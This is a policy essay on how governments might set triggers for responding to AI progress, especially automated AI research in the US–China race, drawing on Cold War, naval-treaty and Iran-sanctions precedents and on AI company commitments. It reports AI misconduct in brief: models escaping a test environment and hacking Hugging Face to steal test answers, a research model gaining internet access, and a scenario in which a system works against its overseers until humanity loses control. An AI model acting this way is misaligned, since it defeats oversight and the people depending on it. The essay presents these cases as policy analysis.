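The Americans detected the Soviet test quickly. An Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific on September 3, and President Harry Truman announced the explosion on September 23. But the test was a signpost that appeared only after the assumption had failed. The lead in nuclear weapons had lasted four years, about half as long as the CIA's most probable date implied. Some American officials had expected a uranium shortage to slow the Soviet program, and Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. An analyst who judges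 China's progress only by its chip supply could make the same mistake if Chinese developers steal or copy what they need. China's progress would also be harder to detect, because training a model releases nothing like radioactive dust.

The missile gap was a false alarm. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The 1958 analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting about his missiles.

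Hannas and colleagues cite the missile gap as a reason to monitor China's AI work closely, because accurate data can prevent a crash program against an imaginary threat. Satellites did correct the estimate of Soviet missiles in 1961, but Kennedy had begun to expand American missile forces earlier that year. The expansion continued after the correction, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

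## Automated AI research as a trigger for a new security posture

American officials had three years to correct the missile-gap estimate, because building hundreds of missiles takes years. They might have much less time to correct a mistake about AI, since developers increasingly use AI to do AI research and could speed up their own progress. Forecasters and AI executives therefore single out automated research as the signpost that should make governments reconsider their security posture. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and might never reach it, but could do so before most institutions were ready.

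### How a small lead grows

Take a country whose developers are three months ahead. AI triples the speed of their research for six months, while the rival's developers continue at normal speed. The leader completes 18 months of normal-pace work and the rival completes six, so the lead becomes 3 + 18 − 6 = 15 months. In general, if normal speed is 1:

*new lead* = *old lead* + (*leader's speed* − 1) × *months elapsed*

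| Leader's research speed | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times normal | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 1.9 times normal | 8.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3 times normal | 15 months | 27 months |

These are months of normal-pace work, so the rival might catch up in fewer calendar months. If it later tripled its own speed, it could do 15 months of work in five. It might also speed up after only three months, when its systems matched those the leader had at the start. The gap would then stop growing at nine months of normal-pace work, which the rival could do in three calendar months. It would be three calendar months behind, as it was at the start, but that lag would now represent three times as much progress.

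The problem is worse if the rival automates first. A rival at triple speed gains two months on a normal-pace leader every month, so an eight-month lead would be gone in four. Under the trigger formula from the Megaspeed case, a government that needs a three-month lead and takes 12 months to detect a change and respond would have to act when its lead was 3 + 2 × 12 = 27 months. No current estimate gives the United States a lead close to that long, so planners have to watch the speed of research itself, because a trigger based on the length of the lead would come too late.

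### What could keep the lead small

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does half of the research work ten times faster, the total speeds up only 1.8 times, and even infinitely fast AI would at most double the speed. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the total speeds up 3.6 times. Code review is already one such limit at Anthropic, where engineers cannot review code as fast as the company's Claude models write it. Anthropic expects computing power to largely set the pace if research becomes fully automatic. Chip controls would then matter more than they do now, since a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips would gain less from equally good automated researchers.

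Diminishing returns could also slow the leader, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If each improvement took twice as much work as the one before, a laboratory working at triple speed would take longer to make the third than it took to make the first at normal speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that researchers from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding covers only one company, and returns may take longer than a year to diminish.

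Theft and copying could erase the lead. A training method could fit in a document, so it is easier to steal than a large quantity of chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if American companies automated AI research soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights. A 15-month lead in methods is therefore worth much less to a company with poor security.

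### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how automated research could transform US–China competition. Published in April 2025, it is a month-by-month scenario that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues aimed to predict the future, not to recommend a policy.

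AI 2027 measures automation with a research multiplier, the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, so it does not measure overall AI progress.

| Date in the scenario | Research multiplier | US–China turning point |
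|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 | China, about six months behind, pools its AI research in a national project |
| Early 2027 | 3 | Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the United States retaliates with attempts at sabotage |
| Autumn 2027 | 50 | China is about two months behind, and American overseers must choose between racing and slowing down |

In March 2027, OpenBrain has a vast workforce of superhuman AI coders, but the multiplier on the pace of algorithmic research rises only to 4, because coding is just one part of the work. By autumn, AI does the other parts too. At a multiplier of 50, two months produce about eight years of progress at the normal pace, so even a two-month lead looks decisive. By then, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their newest system is working against them. In one of the scenario's endings, the overseers race on and humanity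 loses control. In the other, they slow down, concentrate American computing power in one project to lengthen the lead, and use part of that lead to work on safety.

Kokotajlo and colleagues were never confident that the takeoff would happen in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median date had slipped to 2028 before publication, although 2027 was still the single most likely year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

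Their forecasts have moved in both directions. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

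METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that pace by November had been less than 4%. Their methods now produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on METR's estimate, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that tied its posture to these forecasts would have relaxed it in the winter and tightened it again by the autumn, so it would do better to watch the measurements behind the forecasts.

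### Four ways to measure research automation

| Measure | Recent value | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, as of May 2026 | The company |
| Length of tasks completed | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026 | Anyone who can test the model |
| Speed-up of researchers | About fourfold by Anthropic staff's own estimate, in March 2026 | Outsiders, if the company lets them run a trial |
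| Progress relative to computing power | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times its earlier pace, in October 2026; no public figure per unit of computing power | METR, with the company's permission |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to collect but the least informative, because a laboratory could write much more code without discovering anything. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it is based on lines of code, regardless of quality.

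Task length is a better test of ability. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, so it grows about eightfold a year instead of threefold. But Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore prefer, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

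Researchers' own estimates of that speed-up are unreliable. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to discount surveys. Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 employees, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A controlled trial would give better evidence, but some researchers would have to work without AI, and few companies in a race would agree to that for long.

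Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is automating experiments faster than judgment. When the company asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, models read the record of a real research session up to a point where the researcher had chosen poorly, then proposed the next step. Mythos Preview's proposal was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

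The most useful measure for a planner is progress relative to computing power, because it separates gains that come from more chips from gains that come from something else, such as more productive researchers. No company publishes this ratio, but METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying a related question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

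This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is fragile. Other ways of analysing the data gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it multiplied the pace of research by 1.7 on METR's main estimate but only by 1.3 on the all-developer estimate. The benchmark also favours tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

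The same evidence bears on Anthropic's own threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the company called it plausible in the private version of its report that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view on November 5, nearly four months later. At 1.9 times normal speed, Anthropic would have done about seven months of normal-pace work in that time, so even a reviewer with inside access reported late.

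OpenAI set one of its thresholds much higher. Its April 2025 safety framework counted self-improvement as "critical" if, among other tests, developing a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, and this pace lasted several months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has named March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher, while admitting that OpenAI might miss it.

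American officials can learn little about China from these measures. They can test the models that Chinese companies release, but they cannot count the companies' code, survey their staff or inspect their experiments. The first clear sign of automated research will therefore probably come from an American company. Officials will then have to guess whether China is months behind or already doing the same.

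### One signpost, two postures

Someone who wants to race China can read METR's result as a reason to hurry. If automation multiplies a lead, whichever country automates AI research first might move out of the other's reach. On that view, the US government should guard model weights like military secrets, deny China more chips, and help American companies build data centres faster.

The case for a joint slowdown starts from the same acceleration, and holds that the winner of the race would be unable to control its system. People need time to check each generation of AI before it helps build the next, and faster research leaves them less. Anthropic warns that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher,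 and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

To settle this argument, officials would have to judge how fast research is moving, whether developers can control their systems, and whether China would match any restraint. A sensible trigger would therefore combine signposts. Fast research alone might warrant tighter security and a review. If models also evaded oversight in tests, that might warrant a slowdown, even one with serious drawbacks.

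Better protection against theft makes sense whether the government chooses to race or to slow down, since theft could take away its lead in the first case and the extra time it had gained in the second. But secrecy makes restraint harder to prove. A newly fortified American laboratory would look much the same to Beijing whether its owners planned to race or to pause. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is good security but also keeps the public from checking the result.

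### The employee letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week of bad news had helped the statement. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

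The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Its reception suggested a stronger demand, but Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not ask any company to slow down. In adaptive planning terms, the signers wanted a prepared action but did not say what should trigger it. Preparing early is worthwhile because a government that waits for the trigger before building ways to verify a slowdown will have a decision lag of years.

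Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signers turned to Washington. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. The US government can change this among American companies by binding them all at once, but it has no such power over Chinese companies.

### Amodei's speed limit

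In September, Amodei proposed a broader plan that combined outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control by democratic governments and industry over the pace of AI development, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, turned this plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

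The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
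- Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

Of the proposals, the waiting period targets automated research most directly. It is a trigger with a fixed response, and its success would depend on how the law defined "significantly more capable". RAND's players similarly needed a test for AGI.

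Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work can go ahead. The delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them at any time.

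A wait costs less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model:

*work lost* = *length of wait* × (*speed with new model* − *speed with old model*)

If a new model would raise research speed from two to three times normal, a 14-day wait loses two weeks of normal-pace work, and a wait of 60 to 90 days loses two to three months. With three such upgrades in a year, each adding the same amount of speed, the longer wait would lose six to nine months. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. The longer wait in the legal version could use up much of that lead, but only if China were moving faster than the waiting company. A company that worked at double speed while it waited would still pull further ahead of a rival working at normal speed.

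### Too short, too convenient, or too trusting

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving toward a cliff in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could make a real difference to safety research, while the shorter ones would mainly be useful as a rehearsal, to show whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers.

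Other critics distrust Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but objected that Anthropic was winning this one, and that the industry should not police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were received coolly outside the company. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

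The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A rich company could afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer approaching the frontier. But a waiting period would most set back whichever company has just trained the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Congress could adopt the idea and reduce the conflict of interest by having a public agency set the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

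The hardest objection is that China would not wait. An American law cannot bind a Chinese laboratory, and a breach would be almost undetectable. Anthropic notes that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A waiting period is even harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a company would breach it by using a finished model inside its own data centre. Embedded evaluators could detect this at an American laboratory, but the United States could not detect it at a Chinese one unless China admitted comparable inspectors.

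The United States could accept a 14-day wait whatever China did, but a 90-day wait for every generation would require either a comfortable lead or some Chinese restraint. Congress could tie the length of the wait to the size of the lead, for example by requiring 90 days while the lead on private tests exceeded nine months and 30 days once it fell below six. Companies would then have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, so the government would have to measure the lead itself.

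## Triggers fixed in advance compared with case-by-case judgment

A waiting period tied to the size of the lead would change whenever the measured lead changed, leaving officials little to decide. Governments seldom give up that much discretion, because they expect to know more when they have to act than when they write the rule. Three naval powers gave up some of their discretion in 1936, and enough of their correspondence is now public to judge the result.

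### The escalator clause of 1936

The United States, Britain and France signed the second London Naval Treaty in March 1936, after Japan walked out of the talks. The text, published by NavWeaps as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Such limits are dangerous if a country outside the treaty ignores them, so the treaty provided a way to raise each one.

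The gun limit would rise automatically from 14 inches to 16 if any signatory of the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted the lower limit by April 1, 1937. Japan declined on March 27, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937), and the limit rose without a vote or a finding of fact.

The tonnage limit was subject to an "escalator clause" that left more to judgment. The clause applied if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship over the limits. Any party could then exceed them as far as it thought its security required, but it first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and consult them for three months. Members had a good signpost for one another because they had to announce a ship's displacement and guns at least four months before laying its keel, but Japan had no such obligation.

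In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships well over 35,000 tons and planned a third, according to an essay on NavWeaps. On February 5 Britain asked Japan for information and assurances. Britain warned that it would have to assume the worst if Japan did not answer adequately by February 20, according to a newspaper report of the note in the archive Papers Past. Japan refused on February 12 and also declined to discuss future limits, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515* (1938).

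Japan could still have kept the clause from being invoked by giving assurances about its shipbuilding, but it never gave them. Around the beginning of March, its ambassador in London privately asked what assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to declare that it was not building ships over the limits and had no present intention of doing so, to disclose the largest tonnages and guns it planned, and to give warning of any change. The American chargé, Johnson, reported in *500.A15A5 Construction/124* that Parliament would hear only that the assurances were satisfactory, so Japan could have kept the figures out of the press.

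The treaty powers did not prove their case either. France said it could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, US secretary of state Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" and that using the clause was therefore open to serious objection. But he also held that Japan's refusal to share information affected American security.

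Britain and the United States invoked the clause anyway. Britain argued in its note that because Japan would not deny the reports, it had to regard them as substantially correct, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. *The Times* saw a "bare possibility" that the three months' delay might still make larger ships unnecessary, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL EXPANSION*. Japan did not even intend to reply, according to Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938). On June 30 the three powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches (Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*, 1938).

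London and Washington could not establish the size of Japan's ships, so they relied on Japan's refusal to answer instead. The refusal was imperfect evidence, since Japan gave a plausible innocent reason for it, that a weaker navy cannot safely disclose its plans. But they correctly inferred that Japan was building ships over the limit. It had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* on November 4, 1937, less than eight months before the limit rose.

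The treaty powers badly underestimated the scale of the violation. *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Attachés in Tokyo had at one point expected ships of up to 50,000 tons, according to the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5/846*, but by 1938 most guessed about 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Japan encouraged the error by calling the guns "special type 40 cm", or about 16 inches. In October 1942 American naval intelligence put the ships at only 35,000 tons. In February 1944 analysts worked out the true size of the guns from a photograph, but the design experts who agreed with them then argued that such a ship would be impractical. A trigger that depends only on whether a rival has crossed a line can work on poor information, but a response in proportion to the violation requires a reliable estimate of its scale.

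Using the clause against Japan also loosened the limits on Germany, which signed a similar protocol the same day. France had seen this danger and said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

### A trigger built to survive a veto

Western governments wanted United Nations sanctions to return if Iran broke the 2015 nuclear deal, but Russia or China could veto new sanctions in the Security Council. Under Resolution 2231, once a participant reports a significant breach, the Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions (UN News, 2025). A permanent member can veto that resolution, but if it fails, the old sanctions return automatically and no member can veto their return.

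Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" in August 2025. On September 19 the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour, including Russia's and China's, and nine against (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). The sanctions returned on September 27.

The mechanism was automatic only after somebody had chosen to start it. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's enrichment limits since 2019, the year after the United States left the deal, but the Europeans waited six years to act. Their power to do so was due to expire in October 2025 (Axios, *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran*, 2025), which probably explains the timing. By the time they acted, Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Washington had tried to start snapback itself in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost that right by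 leaving the deal. The terms of a trigger therefore have to specify who may use it, including after a change of government.

The Europeans had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend its latest agreement with the inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The penalty for one violation thus made further violations harder to detect. The sanctions are also hard to lift again, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution to do so.

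### Why a government might bind itself

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the case for binding rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best policy. Builders foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying to protect houses it didn't want. A law against building would have left it better off, even though it chose sensibly at every stage.

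A threat against a rival has the same weakness. Sanctions, sabotage and larger warships burden the government that uses them, so it may prefer to ignore a violation, and a rival that expects this has less reason to hold back. Fixing the trigger in advance makes the threat more credible. It also saves time, because officials have already argued about the response, and it limits wishful thinking, because they set the standard of evidence before they know whose policy the evidence will count against.

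A rule deters only if it distinguishes restraint from violation. Suppose crossing a line is worth *G* to a rival and the response would cost it *L*. The response follows a crossing with probability *p*, and follows by mistake with probability *q* when the rival has not crossed. The rival does better by holding back only if:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, the difference between *p* and *q* must exceed one third. A government that decides case by case might respond to 30% of crossings and never by mistake, but that difference of 30 percentage points is not quite enough. A fixed trigger that responds to 80% of crossings and misfires 20% of the time gives a difference of 60 points, which is more than enough. With a poorer measure that catches only 50% of crossings and still misfires 20% of the time, the difference falls to 30 points. Deterrence then fails, although the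 government responds to more crossings than it did case by case, because a rival that expects punishment anyway gains little from restraint.

Case-by-case judgment works better than a fixed trigger when the measure is poor or the rival is gaming it. The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies then competed by building "treaty cruisers" right up to the maximum, and France and Japan took particular advantage, according to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*. The limits became design targets, as the 2023 chip thresholds did for Nvidia's H20.

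The treaty of 1936 contained a partial remedy. It banned new warships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons for several years, so that nobody could build a super-cruiser and call it a small battleship, as Hansard's *HC Deb 20 July 1937 vol 326 cc2001-53* (1937) explains. A navy that wanted a smaller ship could no longer stop just below the battleship line and had to stay far below it.

Unexpected developments are harder to cover with a rule fixed in advance. For example, a trigger written in 2023 to detect huge training runs would have missed the cheap extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

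### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is the best-known deterrence proposal for AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power can let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would have reason to sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this sabotage might not try to build superintelligence.

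Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes the AI powers' situation. To make it more stable, they want states to clarify which actions would bring which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and make projects transparent enough for rivals to tell an ordinary one from a bid for dominance.

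David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the proposed trigger, a "bid for dominance", arguing that deterrence needs clearer red lines, set early enough for sabotage still to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold focused on the difficulty of detection. He argued that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress when a better algorithm can replace hardware, that a breakthrough may come too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state that misreads the signs may attack a harmless project. AI development is harder to interpret than a large nuclear attack, which could not be mistaken for ordinary commerce.

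Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They proposed watching for an attempt to hand AI research over to AI, which they saw as the most likely route to a sudden, decisive advantage. They argued that states have deterred one another with imprecise red lines before and can clarify these through talks. They also doubted that a state could keep determined spies from discovering a project that needed enormous facilities and many employees.

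Automated research is a better red line than dominance because it describes an activity instead of an intention, but it is very hard to see from outside. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, reported months late. A foreign intelligence agency would know less, and probably later, so it would have a low *p*, a high *q*, or both. Spies might establish that a large project exists, but they could not tell from its size alone how much of the research AI was doing.

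MAIM's threat of sabotage is most credible for the attacks that are least likely to deter a rival. Spoiling a training run might set a rival back a few weeks, and a mistaken attack would do limited harm if it stayed secret. But a rival that took the sabotage for an ordinary malfunction would have no reason to hold back next time. Openly attacking a data centre would send a clear message but risk war between nuclear powers. MAIM's more modest recommendations, such as building data centres away from cities, are easier to defend because they would limit the harm whether or not the threat deters anyone.

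### Red lines for what a system can do

A model's abilities are easier to test than a government's intentions, at least if the model is public. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) proposes judging Chinese AI by what it can do instead of how far it trails American AI. A Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign by itself would endanger the United States even if an American system were better. Remler also argues that watching the gap makes officials complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

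Remler's clearest threshold is a fully automated cyberattack. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, three leading Chinese models could handle common security tests but needed human guidance for complex, multi-step attacks. In June, Remler thought Chinese systems could cross the threshold by the end of 2026.

Most of Remler's recommendations would improve measurement. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese AI release, and other agencies would get the classified findings within 96 hours. The department's three published assessments each appeared weeks or months after testing was complete. National laboratories would secretly test AI capabilities in military planning, cyberattack and biological weapons design. Officials from allied countries would meet monthly to compare evidence and plan joint action.

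Remler's list does not specify a response for when a model crosses a line. Remler also wants tougher measures, including tighter export controls and investment restrictions, but thinks the government cannot calibrate them without better analysis. Doing the analysis first is reasonable, but it does not shorten the decision lag. Faster assessments would help American companies decide whether to adopt an openly released model, but nobody could recall copies that others had already downloaded. The only fixed consequence on the list applies to the group of allies, which Remler says should dissolve if it achieves nothing measurable in its first year.

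Absolute capability thresholds complement measures of the American lead over China. A hospital defending its network needs to know what an attacker's model can do, regardless of the size of that lead. But a government deciding how long it can test its own system before release still needs to know how close its rival is.

Stokes wants the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to define the intelligence they would need for extreme measures such as strikes on data centres. The naval case shows why they should set a strict standard in advance. In 1938 a suspicion and a refusal to answer were enough, because the response was permission to build larger ships. In 2003 the United States treated gaps in Iraq's weapons declarations as a sign of hidden stockpiles and invaded, but Iraq had none.

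Before a strike, agencies might require independent sources pointing to the same site, evidence of what its chips are doing, and a written case against the strike from analysts who doubt it. Secrecy should count for very little as evidence, since American laboratories also hide their research. Even the reasonably good monitoring system in the Megaspeed example produced more than two false alarms for every true one. CNAS also wants AGI on the agenda of a diplomatic channel with China, where Beijing could offer the kind of assurance that Britain sought from Japan.

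### Whether companies keep their promises

AI companies have tested fixed triggers on themselves. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments". Under these, if a model reaches a stated capability, its developer must delay development or release unless stated protections are in place.

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023 and has revised it several times. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between routine tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. A trigger took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic training make a biological or similar weapon. It applied stricter protections without waiting for proof, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. About a week earlier, however, the company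 had narrowed the security standard for those protections so that it covered fewer threats from insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in its original policy, a unilateral promise to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its safeguards. The company said that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers continued. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The new policy also requires regular public risk reports, which have given outsiders such as METR something specific to criticize. Still, the revision is a clear case of Kydland and Prescott's problem, because the company made the promise when a pause was a remote prospect and withdrew it as a pause became more likely.

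OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes an escalator clause that allows the company to relax safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The 1936 treaty required a government to consult the others for three months, whereas OpenAI can make these judgments itself.

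OpenAI has also stopped work twice at its own discretion. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

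Case-by-case judgment can respond to warnings that fixed triggers miss, as the September pause shows. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and a model could get past its network restrictions without meeting any of them. But the pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided when it would end. The pause and Anthropic's record suggest that companies will act on a warning when that means a delay of a few days or extra security. Longer delays probably need an outside authority, which Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would provide.

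### Triggers that compel a review

Between an automatic response and complete discretion lie several arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic change | The gun limit in 1937 | The limit rises |
| Reversed default | Snapback, after a participant gives notice | Sanctions return |
| Burden on those who want to proceed | Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 | Stricter protections apply |
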